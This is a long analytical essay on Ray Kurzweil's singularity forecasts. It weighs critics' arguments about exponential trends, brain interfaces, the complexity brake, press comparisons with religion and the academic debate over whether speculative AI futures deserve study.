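Two of Kurzweil's hardware dates have now passed. In 2001 he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and forecast that supercomputers would match it by 2010. The fastest machine of late 2010 reached about 2.6 × 10¹⁵, and supercomputers passed his figure in 2013, so his forecast was about three years early. He also forecast that $1,000 would buy the same power around 2023. A leading graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and reached roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second by its maker's most favourable figure, which was for the low-precision arithmetic that suits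 neural networks. That is about 25 times less computing power per dollar than he expected. The price of computing kept falling, but not at the accelerating rate he predicted.

### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's book opens with a chart that combines fifteen lists of key events from the Big Bang to the internet. The gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. He wrote that the trend didn't depend on his own choice of events, since the lists came from sources as varied as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

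Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, reviewed the book in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He explained that he had collected fourteen of the lists in two of his own articles, and that they were not all independent. One had reached him without dates, so he had added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the material came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

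The chart has a deeper fault that better lists would not fix. Suppose a historian picks events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, and on Kurzweil's axes they form a straight line. People in any century who know the recent past better than the remote past will tend to write such lists, and the line will always run towards the date of writing. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a later analysis of the series, treats it as a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. If the acceleration partly reflects what people remember, that date means very little.

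Modis's main objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

*X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))*

where *M* is the ceiling, *t₀* the midpoint and *a* the steepness. Growth is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the ceiling. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When the quantity has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by *p*/(1 − *p*). The difference is 1 per cent when growth is 1 per cent complete, 11 per cent when it is 10 per cent complete, and 100 per cent at the midpoint.

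Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve. He replied that when one reaches its limit, engineers move to another, as they had already done four times, and that the chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. Physics sets the final limit, which he calculated would allow a one-kilogram computer at least 10⁴² calculations per second. Modis answered in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which must also level off. Kurzweil agreed that it would, but only long after 2045, so they disagreed about how high the limit was.

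Modis tried to calculate the ceiling on growth from the "knee", Kurzweil's word for the point where an exponential seems to shoot up. An exponential has no such point, and when Modis drew one curve at four different scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He still reasoned that if the present is a knee, in the sense that growth has begun to transform society, past cases show how much growth remains. From American oil production, world population and Moore's law, he estimated a ceiling of 7 to 14 times the level at the knee.

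This estimate is much weaker than the rest of his case. He had just shown that the knee depends on the observer, and for Moore's law he had assumed the ceiling he needed. No one can determine an S-curve's ceiling from its early part, because high and low ceilings produce nearly the same points there.

Modis's own forecasts proved too low. In 2012 he wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population. Within a decade more than nine in ten American adults were online. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M2 Max of 2023 had 67 billion, over twenty times as many. Doubling every two years would have given about 140 billion, so growth had slowed, as Modis expected, but the count was already far above his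 ceiling.

Modis returned to the milestones in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020). He calculated that an exponential trend implied great milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His logistic curve put the next one around 2033. These predictions can be tested, but Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone who considers the smartphone or deep learning as important as the internet would judge the same years differently.

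Modis called Kurzweil's work "para-science" and admitted he gave up reading the book around page 150. In the same review, he recalled that the BBC programme *Horizon* had once found his own articles on the subject "too speculative".

### Nordmann's brain interface

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, doubted that progress was accelerating at all. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), written for the same *IEEE Spectrum* report as Jones's criticism of nanotechnology, he compared his life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s she saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly computers and the contraceptive pill. The comparison is a useful reminder that faster chips do not necessarily change people's lives more, but, like the milestone chart, it depends on one man's choice of inventions.

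Nordmann's discussion of brain-to-computer interfaces is easier to test. He wrote that people could send 2 bits a minute from the brain to a computer in 2002, and 40 bits, or five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts argued that at this rate the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann names no source for the figures, but they are useful for an exercise in extrapolation.

An exponential through the two points multiplies the rate by 20 every four years:

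*R(t) = 2 × 20^((t − 2002)/4)*

Linguists who compared seventeen languages in 2019 found that speech carries about 39 bits a second, or 2,340 a minute. The exponential curve through the two measurements passes that rate in 2011. A straight line through the same points rises by 9.5 bits a minute each year, reaching 173 bits a minute in 2020 and the rate of speech in about 2248. Both curves fit the measurements, but neither gives the enthusiasts' date.

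Researchers now report their results in words, so the table converts both curves from bits to words and compares them with what people with paralysis achieved using implants. The conversion follows Nordmann's figures, which use eight bits per letter, or 40 bits for a five-letter word.

| Year | Straight line (words a minute) | Exponential (words a minute) | Reported with implants (words a minute) |
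|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 36,000 | 18, by imagining handwriting |
| 2023 | 5 | 340,000 | 62 and 78, by attempting to speak |

Speech implants were still at an early stage in 2020. That year a team in San Francisco decoded sentences with very few errors, but the volunteers could speak normally and were reading from a small fixed set. In 2021, the first user who could not speak managed about 15 words a minute, from a vocabulary of 50. Conversation runs at around 150 words a minute. In 2023, teams at Stanford and in San Francisco reported the speeds in the table, with about one word in four wrong.

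Researchers have since improved accuracy more than speed. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease could converse at about 32 words a minute, with more than 97 per cent of the words correct. In 2025 the same group turned another stream of his brain signals into a synthetic voice with a delay of about a fortieth of a second, but listeners understood only about 60 per cent of the words.

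Nordmann was right that the 2020 forecast would fail, but less right about why. He thought that faster interfaces would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The fast implants mostly avoid this problem by reading the commands that the brain sends to the mouth or hand, and software that predicts likely words corrects many of the errors. Progress came from a change of method, which fits Kurzweil's account of successive technologies, but nobody could have predicted when it would come by extrapolating from the old method's results.

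### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 article for *Technology Review*, that better hardware only runs today's software faster. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary of their argument by AI Impacts, lists three ways to get software with human-level intelligence: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain without understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

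They called the obstacle to understanding the brain a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their central passage, which says that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. In terms of Kurzweil's model, this assumes that each new piece of knowledge adds less than the one before, which makes growth much slower than exponential.

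Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read his book and had cited only his 2001 essay. The complaint was fair, because the book has a chapter on software. Kurzweil had never claimed that hardware was enough. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, eventually with microscopic robots in its blood vessels, and to copy its methods.

Kurzweil answered the complexity argument first by pointing to the genome. Human DNA contains about 800 million bytes, and he estimated that removing repetition would shrink it to between 30 and 100 million, less than the program for Microsoft Word. He reasoned that the brain's design must fit within that amount. The cerebellum holds more than half of the brain's neurons, yet the genome describes its basic wiring only once and cells repeat the pattern billions of times. Kurzweil also pointed to working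 simulations, including a 10,000-neuron model of the cerebellum that learned to "blink" at a tone roughly as people and animals do.

Even a short genetic description of the brain can be very hard to understand. The genome specifies proteins, and the brain emerges from their interactions in a growing body, which nobody can work out from the code alone. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons, but when Allen and Greaves wrote 25 years later, no simulation reproduced the worm's full behaviour. Kurzweil's limit on the information evolution needed to specify a brain therefore does not limit how long scientists will need to understand one.

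Both sides expected human-level AI to come mainly from neuroscience. But engineers have since made most of their progress by training large artificial networks on text and other data, which is closest to the third route on Allen's list. The complexity brake may well be real, but it has slowed brain research more than AI development.

### Trends and laws

Allen and Greaves also objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics. It describes past rates of progress and may stop holding. The philosopher Karl Popper had made the general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He distinguished laws, which apply wherever and whenever their conditions are met, from trends, which describe one stretch of history and last only as long as the conditions that produce them. Even a trend of population growth that had lasted thousands of years, he wrote, could change within a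 decade.

Popper also argued that nobody can forecast history as a whole, because its course depends heavily on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance.

Kurzweil's best reply compares technology to a gas. Physicists can't predict the path of a single molecule, but they can predict how the gas as a whole behaves. Similarly, he wrote, nobody can say which company or design will succeed, but the overall price and power of computing follow a predictable course. This answers Popper quite well for computing, because Kurzweil did not need to know who would invent the integrated circuit to expect cheaper machines.

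The comparison fails in two places. Physicists have tested the gas laws on many gases and can explain them from the motion of molecules, whereas the history of technology has happened only once. Human-level AI also needs particular discoveries, not just a lower average price, and a chart of computing costs doesn't show when someone will find the right software or how many more ideas that will take.

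Trends can still be useful despite Popper's objection. Kurzweil attributed his trend to better tools, growing budgets and the arrival of a new technology whenever an old one reaches its limits. A forecaster can check whether those conditions still hold, though calling the trend a law discourages people from checking.

### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil often cited his record as a reason to believe his predictions for 2029 and 2045. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a year or two, for a combined 86 per cent. He rated 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

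Scoring of this kind depends heavily on the scorer's judgment. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, for example, Kurzweil forecast that "by 2009, computers will disappear". He expected glasses and contact lenses to write images directly onto the retina, and people to have very fast wireless connections everywhere. By 2009 many people had wireless internet on their phones, but nobody was buying contact lenses with a display. A scorer could count this as one failure, as a partial success, or as several predictions, some of which came true.

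Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers judge the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009, which he split into 172 statements. He recruited them online, mainly through the forum LessWrong, and nine took part. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, rating them on a five-point scale from true to false. Their 531 ratings, published in 2013, were split roughly evenly between right and wrong.

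Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's forecasts for 2019. 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and more than half of their ratings were a plain "false". The volunteers were not a representative group, and many of the statements are correlated, so the exact proportions matter less than the decline in accuracy. Kurzweil maintained that forecasters overestimate short-term change and underestimate long-term change because they ignore exponential growth, but his own forecasts did worse at twenty years than at ten, mostly because he expected too much.

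Getting half right is a respectable result for detailed ten-year forecasts, and Armstrong thought so too. But most of the statements concerned consumer technology such as portable computers and wireless networks. A good record on these is useful for judging forecasts about the near future of electronics, though it is very weak evidence about machines a billion times more capable than humanity.

### The 2029 forecast now

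Kurzweil has kept both dates, repeating them in a 2024 sequel to his book. When he first gave 2029 for human-level AI, most researchers thought it far too early. As of late 2026, that date falls within the range that serious forecasters give, though many still expect a longer wait.

Whether a machine has matched human intelligence will depend on the test. Kurzweil's usual standard is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell them apart. In a 2025 study, judges talked for five minutes to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to play a human character, and took it for the person 73 per cent of the time. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with every candidate. Requiring an AI to "do everything that any human being can do" is a much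 stricter standard because it includes physical work, and no current system meets it.

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, he will still have been largely wrong about how it would be achieved. He expected microscopic robots to scan the brain from inside, and none have done so. But he also wrote in 2001 that computers would learn to read during the second decade of the century and could then read "all of the world's literature", which roughly describes how engineers now train language models.

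## The press and the comparison with religion, 2000–2012

Modis, Nordmann and Allen disputed Kurzweil's curves. Many of the journalists who covered him in the same years asked what kind of belief the singularity was, and often called it a religion or science fiction. One of their jokes, "the rapture of the nerds", has been repeated ever since.

### From a novel to the newspapers

In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The Scottish writer Ken MacLeod applied the word to computers in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel in which a group called the Outwarders have uploaded their minds. A participant in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, an online discussion with Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), recalled that the heroine mocks the Outwarders with roughly the phrase "the Rapture of the nerds". The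 novelist Charles Stross added that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere, so nobody in the discussion knew who coined it.

Readers soon began to use the phrase independently of the story. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review of the novel, used it as another name for the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, told a transhumanist mailing list that in the novel "people like us are clearly the bad guys". Cory Doctorow and Stross (2006) used the phrase for a pair of linked stories, and Doctorow admitted that they had "nicked" it from MacLeod.

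MacLeod's heroine is mocking people whose plan has worked, since the Outwarders do become superhuman minds. Markoff (2009) left out this irony in *The Coming Superbrain*, published in *The New York Times* in May 2009, where he wrote that MacLeod had described the singularity as "the Rapture of the nerds". He opened with the new *Terminator* film and reported that some Silicon Valley engineers regarded Kurzweil's hopes as a new form of religion. He also quoted Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, as saying that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die.

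That October, Myers (2009) covered the Singularity Summit in New York for *Forbes* in *Machine Intelligence*. More than 800 people attended, at $498 for a weekend ticket, to hear speakers she called "tech soothsayers". One was David Chalmers, who was about to publish the most careful argument for the singularity, but Myers introduced him as a philosopher who had advised the *Matrix* films.

Some of the religious language came from inside the field. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the main American society for AI, told a newspaper in 2009 that technologists "are replacing religion" and that their ideas echoed the Rapture. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, quoted the remark.

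### The *IEEE Spectrum* report

*IEEE Spectrum* had given the subject a much longer treatment in its special report of June 2008. In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor Glenn Zorpette complained that the science press kept running "essentially credulous" articles. He asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He was only asserting this, but he also gave some reasons. He thought the extrapolations had to be taken on trust, the neuroscience was poor, and the dates were suspiciously convenient for anyone hoping to avoid death. He objected to the claims about immortality rather than machine intelligence, and he expected a conscious machine to arrive eventually.

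Zorpette mostly chose contributors who had not publicly taken a side. The science writer John Horgan and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about consciousness, Rodney Brooks about robots, Hanson about an economy with cheap artificial workers, Richard Jones about nanotechnology, and Bill Arnold about semiconductors. Nordmann attacked extrapolation in "Singular Simplicity". The reporter Sally Adee described a project to map the fruit fly's brain. Vinge wrote the last piece and repeated that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030.

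Some of these articles made claims that can now be checked. Brooks wrote that a truly general AI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and that this might take ten years or a hundred. Eighteen years later, AI systems far exceed a four-year-old's language, but robots still struggle to match a six-year-old's dexterity. Koch and Tononi suggested testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely, and wrote that no program came close. Programs now describe pictures routinely, but few researchers take this as a sign of consciousness.

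The editors presented all this as a contest between faith and doubt, promising "a scorecard of true believers, atheists, and agnostics" in an announcement that Nanowerk carried. They also summarised Jones's article there as a claim that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". Jones had made the much weaker claim that such robots would have to work more like living cells.

The scorecard listed Bostrom as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within thirty years, beside an accurate quotation in which he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. The label and the quotation don't strictly contradict each other, since thirty years from 2008 is 2038. But someone who gives a probability below one half is not professing a faith, and the chart had no category for him. A reporter made the same simplification in Xconomy's *Startups and the Singularity* (2012)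 when he compared the singularity to Scientology, denied that he was calling either a cult, and concluded that "either you believe it or you don't".

The magazine also polled ten people for "Tech Luminaries Address the Singularity". According to the blog Biology in Science Fiction, only three expected the singularity within 70 years: John Casti, who builds computer models of social systems, and the entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman. Gordon Bell of Microsoft broadly supported the idea but had trouble seeing the steps that would lead to it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. Esther Dyson, an investor, was interested instead in a singularity arising from biology.

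The remaining four were more dismissive. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, but without runaway growth. He argued that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially, and that intelligence depends on experience and training as well as on better algorithms. The chip manufacturer T. J. Rodgers didn't believe in technological singularities. Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil had extended, was also a sceptic but said he didn't know why he felt that way.

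The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He said that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and listed the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars that were imagined when he was a child but never arrived. He also said that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

Pinker was right that imagining a technology doesn't make it likely, but he listed only technologies that never arrived. People had also imagined Moon landings and pocket telephones, so a fair test would count how many of a period's imagined technologies arrived. Kurzweil also didn't rely on imagination alone, since he had a century of data on computing costs. Pinker's remark about pixie dust was more relevant to him, because it challenges the step from faster hardware to intelligence.

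### The *Times* feature and Horgan's reply

In June 2010 *The New York Times* ran *Merely Human?* (Vance, 2010), a long feature in its Sunday business section. Vance visited Singularity University, a training centre on a NASA campus in California that Google's cofounder Larry Page had helped set up. About 40 people were taking a nine-day course that cost $15,000. Google's other cofounder, Sergey Brin, addressed them through a screen on a wheeled robot. Google had given the university more than $250,000. Vance wrote that some of Silicon Valley's "smartest and wealthiest people" had embraced the singularity.

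Vance's tone was friendly, though he did call the idea quasi-religious and mention Kurzweil's hope of resurrecting his dead father. He also included critics. The journalist Andrew Orlowski compared the singularity to a lifeboat that rich people were building for themselves. The physicist Jonathan Huebner claimed that progress was slowing down. According to the feature, Huebner had divided the number of innovations by the world's population and found a peak in 1873. Using American patents and the American population, he found one around 1916. A clear weakness of his method is that the world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so his measure would have fallen even if innovation had quadrupled.

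Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* described the *Times* feature as "fairly respectful". The New Atlantis criticized it as credulous and reported that people at a transhumanist conference at Harvard were excited about it only because it had appeared in the *Times*.

Horgan was much harsher in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He called the feature an "enormous puff piece" about a "cult", and made clear that "cult" was his own word. He thought Vance had implied that the singularity deserved to be taken seriously because clever, successful people believed in it. Horgan replied that he knew clever, successful Catholics and Buddhists, whose faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

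Horgan's evidence came from biology. He answered Kurzweil's argument from the small size of the genome by pointing out that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity. He also cited the *Times*'s own reporting that the human genome had produced few medical benefits in its first ten years, and a run of failed Alzheimer's treatments. This was good evidence against Kurzweil's medical timetable and his plan to copy the brain, but it had little bearing on other routes to intelligent machines. Horgan then weakened his case by wondering whether Kurzweil had stopped believing his own claims and was repeating them to sell books and health supplements.

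Singularity Hub, a website sympathetic to the idea, replied that the subject needed better critics. The complaint was partly fair, because Horgan had dismissed Huebner as sounding "as kooky as Kurzweil" without saying what was wrong with Huebner's numbers. But Horgan's argument from biology met the standard Singularity Hub was asking for, and advocates needed to answer it.

### Geraci and Proudfoot

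Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, studied the comparison in detail in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life, but relied mainly on texts. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) summarised the parallels he had found between ancient apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation, and the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

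| Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil forces make good people suffer | Slow, forgetful, mortal bodies hold minds back |
| God will soon intervene, as he has planned | Evolution will soon and inevitably produce superhuman machines |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| God establishes a kingdom free of evil | Minds live in cyberspace and spread through the universe |
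| The dead rise | Computers simulate the dead so well that they live again |

The parallels with religion are close, and anyone can check them against the books. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Geraci's explanation, that these hopes come from Jewish and Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture, is harder to establish. He offers Japan as a contrast. Shinto priests there performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share in the Buddha-nature. But Geraci is comparing American forecasts with Japanese ceremonies, and the two countries differ in many ways besides religion.

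Geraci also argued that themes of salvation lend the books cultural authority. As evidence of their reach, he cited a *Rolling Stone* profile of Kurzweil and a documentary about him, one of 24 films the Tribeca festival accepted from more than 2,200. These show that Kurzweil attracted attention but not that audiences agreed with him, and the *Rolling Stone* writer disagreed. Geraci thought that even critical novelists such as Stross and Doctorow spread the belief by making uploading familiar, but he had no figures on what their readers believed. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" in the discussion with Doctorow and colleagues.

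In "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", a chapter of the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued that digital immortality works as a faith. Her evidence, unlike Geraci's, is mainly philosophical. Moravec and Kurzweil assume that a person is a pattern of information, so that an exact replica is as good as the original. This assumption raises an old puzzle. If a computer runs two perfect copies of the same woman, they can't both be her, since they are two people, yet neither has a better claim than the other. No experiment could settle the matter, because a copy would remember her life and insist that it was her whether or not she had survived. The singularity argument avoids this problem because it needs only a machine that behaves intelligently.

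*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) extended the charge to the singularity as a whole. It concluded that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who believe on faith, because neither reason nor observation supports the belief. The case depends entirely on that premise, and to defend it a critic has to show that Good's argument and Kurzweil's data fail.

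### What the resemblance can show

Advocates disliked the comparison with religion. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, Singularity Utopia (2011) called the singularity "the opposite of religion", because it requires confidence in human skill, not supernatural powers. That is a real difference, although people can be overconfident about human skill too.

A stronger reply is that a forecast can resemble religion and still be true. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day, and the resemblance to Revelation doesn't make their forecast less likely. Geraci accepted this, writing that the religious themes mattered whether or not the predictions were accurate. His study therefore isn't evidence for or against the arrival of superhuman machines.

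Critics can answer that the resemblance to religion still helps explain why weak evidence persuades people. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in Scientific American (*In the Year 9595*, 2012) that he becomes suspicious whenever a "soothsayer writes himself and his generation into the forecast". He thought Kurzweil's date appealed to people because it gave them hope, which a forecast for the year 7510 would not.

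Suppose 40 per cent of engineers would believe in the singularity if it were coming, and 5 per cent if it were not. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that one randomly chosen engineer believes should raise the probability to 40/(40 + 5), or 89 per cent. If hope of eternal life raises the second figure to 35 per cent, the reader should raise the probability only to 40/(40 + 35), or 53 per cent. The engineer's belief now has little value as evidence, but the arguments and measurements are as good as before. This supports Horgan's point about clever believers. The same reasoning applies to sceptics, because someone who would reject any forecast that sounded religious gives a reader no useful information by rejecting this one.

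The record of earlier forecasts gave the critics better evidence. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, written around 2014, called the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative", but it also cited two failed forecasts by leading AI researchers. Herbert Simon said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. These failures are a reason to distrust forecasts that give confident dates, whatever the forecaster's motives.

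In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who had organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala tested Kelly and Shermer's claim about forecasters' motives. They compared the dates in past predictions of human-level AI with how long each forecaster could expect to live. If the claim were right, many of the dates should have fallen shortly before the forecaster's expected death, but they found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

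## Whether speculation is legitimate: the academic debate, 2007–2013

Between 2007 and 2013, philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether the singularity and radical human enhancement deserved serious study. The faults in Kurzweil's curves did not settle this question, because a forecast with weak support can still concern something worth preparing for. Alfred Nordmann opened the dispute in *NanoEthics*, a year before he attacked Kurzweil's extrapolations in *IEEE Spectrum*.

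### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that both supporters and opponents of human enhancement treat hypothetical problems as present ones. A writer begins a sentence by saying that a certain technology, if it came about, would raise a certain problem. By the end of the sentence, people must deal with the problem now, although nobody has shown that the technology is coming. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional".

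Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If people could ever stop it, he grants, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts today that research can deliver immortality is already complicit in murder. The second claim requires evidence that the research could succeed within a relevant time, and the argument gives no such evidence. Nordmann does not say who made the extreme claim, but he quotes de Grey as seeing "no difference" between saving a life through medicine and saving one by defeating ageing.

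Nordmann found the same slide in the press. In 2006 *The Guardian* called a life expectancy of 110 and routine brain implants within thirty years "anything but" far-fetched. He complained that the article relied on no cognitive scientists or medical researchers and treated the predictions as credible because people were making them. He also traced the forecast that brain interfaces would match speech by 2020 to a workshop's draft minutes, which neither endorsed nor questioned the extrapolation.

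Nordmann thought such arguments did harm because ethical concern is "a scarce resource". While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that relieved tremors and severe depression and could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, called this the opportunity cost of worrying about something that may never happen. Nordmann gave examples but did not count what ethicists worked on, so it is hard to tell how much of their attention went to distant futures.

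Nordmann also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann compared this to creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. He was right that ignorance doesn't make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom asked readers only to consider a possibility, which requires much less evidence than acting on it.

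Nordmann did not want to ban speculation. Philosophers have long used impossible scenarios to test ideas, and he thought immortality was a fine subject for people asking what they want from life, as long as nobody mistook the exercise for foresight. Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, later took a similar middle position. He accepted speculation about future technologies as long as writers made clear what kind of knowledge they were claiming, but he classed it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

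### Probability and importance

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to Nordmann in the same journal in 2008. She argued that ethicists should focus on whatever most promotes what is valuable, which may be neither a current problem nor the most likely future one. She also argued that a sufficiently harmful outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely, and warned that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance until a technology had arrived.

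A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two approaches differ. Suppose a team can work either on a harm already under way or on a disaster that may never happen. The expected benefit of working on either is the chance of the harm, multiplied by the number of lives at stake and the share of them the team could save.

| Problem | Chance | Lives at stake | Share the team could save | Expected lives saved |
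|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under way | 90% | 1,000 | 10% | 90 |
| Speculative disaster | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 100 |
| The same disaster, if less likely | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

Nordmann would send the team to the first problem. Roache's rule narrowly favours the second, but would favour the first if the chance of disaster were below 0.9 per cent. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an event that has never happened is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The share the team could save is just as uncertain, because it is hard to know what work would help against a machine nobody has designed. Roache is right about the principle, but Nordmann's doubts still apply when someone has to put numbers in the table.

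Nordmann's comparison with global warming supports her more than he intended. He praised the public for first making sure that the warming trend was real, and remarked that no one was calling for an ethics of "life in a world-under-water". But in 2008 a Dutch government commission advised the country to prepare for the sea to rise by up to 1.3 metres by 2100, a figure from the upper end of the plausible range. The commission planned for an unlikely outcome because the damage would be so great. But it also had measurements of the sea and a physical model of why it was rising, and nobody had anything similar for machine intelligence.

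*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* also defends speculation, but without relying on probabilities. It uses the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation lets people notice values and raise questions that might otherwise go unheard. That is a good reason to allow speculation, but it doesn't show how much time people should spend on it.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. In the panel's published terms of reference, AAAI cited Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and films about machines escaping control, and promised to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety. The 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. They held their main meeting in February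 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of splicing genes.

That August, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these fears complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook the many opportunities and problems of ordinary AI applications. It wanted researchers to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explain why scientists felt comfortable.

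The report gave little of that explanation. Its main evidence was the pace of the field, which AI scientists found "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress is a good reason to doubt that superhuman machines will arrive within a few years, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could design other machines. The panel gave no probability or date, so its confidence was about as hard to check as that of the futurists it criticised.

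The panel was more open-minded in its recommendations than in its conclusion. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely it was. The panel also called for more work on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Another group imagined malicious software that would learn about people in depth and then secretly act against them. Its members knew of no such attack but recommended research into defences. This was also speculation about a technology that did not exist, but the panel accepted it because existing viruses were already close to it.

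The press gave readers a different impression. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists coverage that includes a July 2009 *New York Times* story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". In a report that followed shortly afterward, the scientists mostly said they were not worried about that.

In undated slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, the panel's co-chair, recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had started to see and hear. Selman credited neural networks based on core ideas from the 1980s, and admitted that the field had not predicted their success. By his account, these results changed researchers' minds, rather than a better argument for an intelligence explosion.

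### Chalmers and his commentators

In 2010, David Chalmers published an argument for the singularity that aimed to make speculation about it rigorous enough to criticise. Its three main premises are that there will be human-level AI, that this will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

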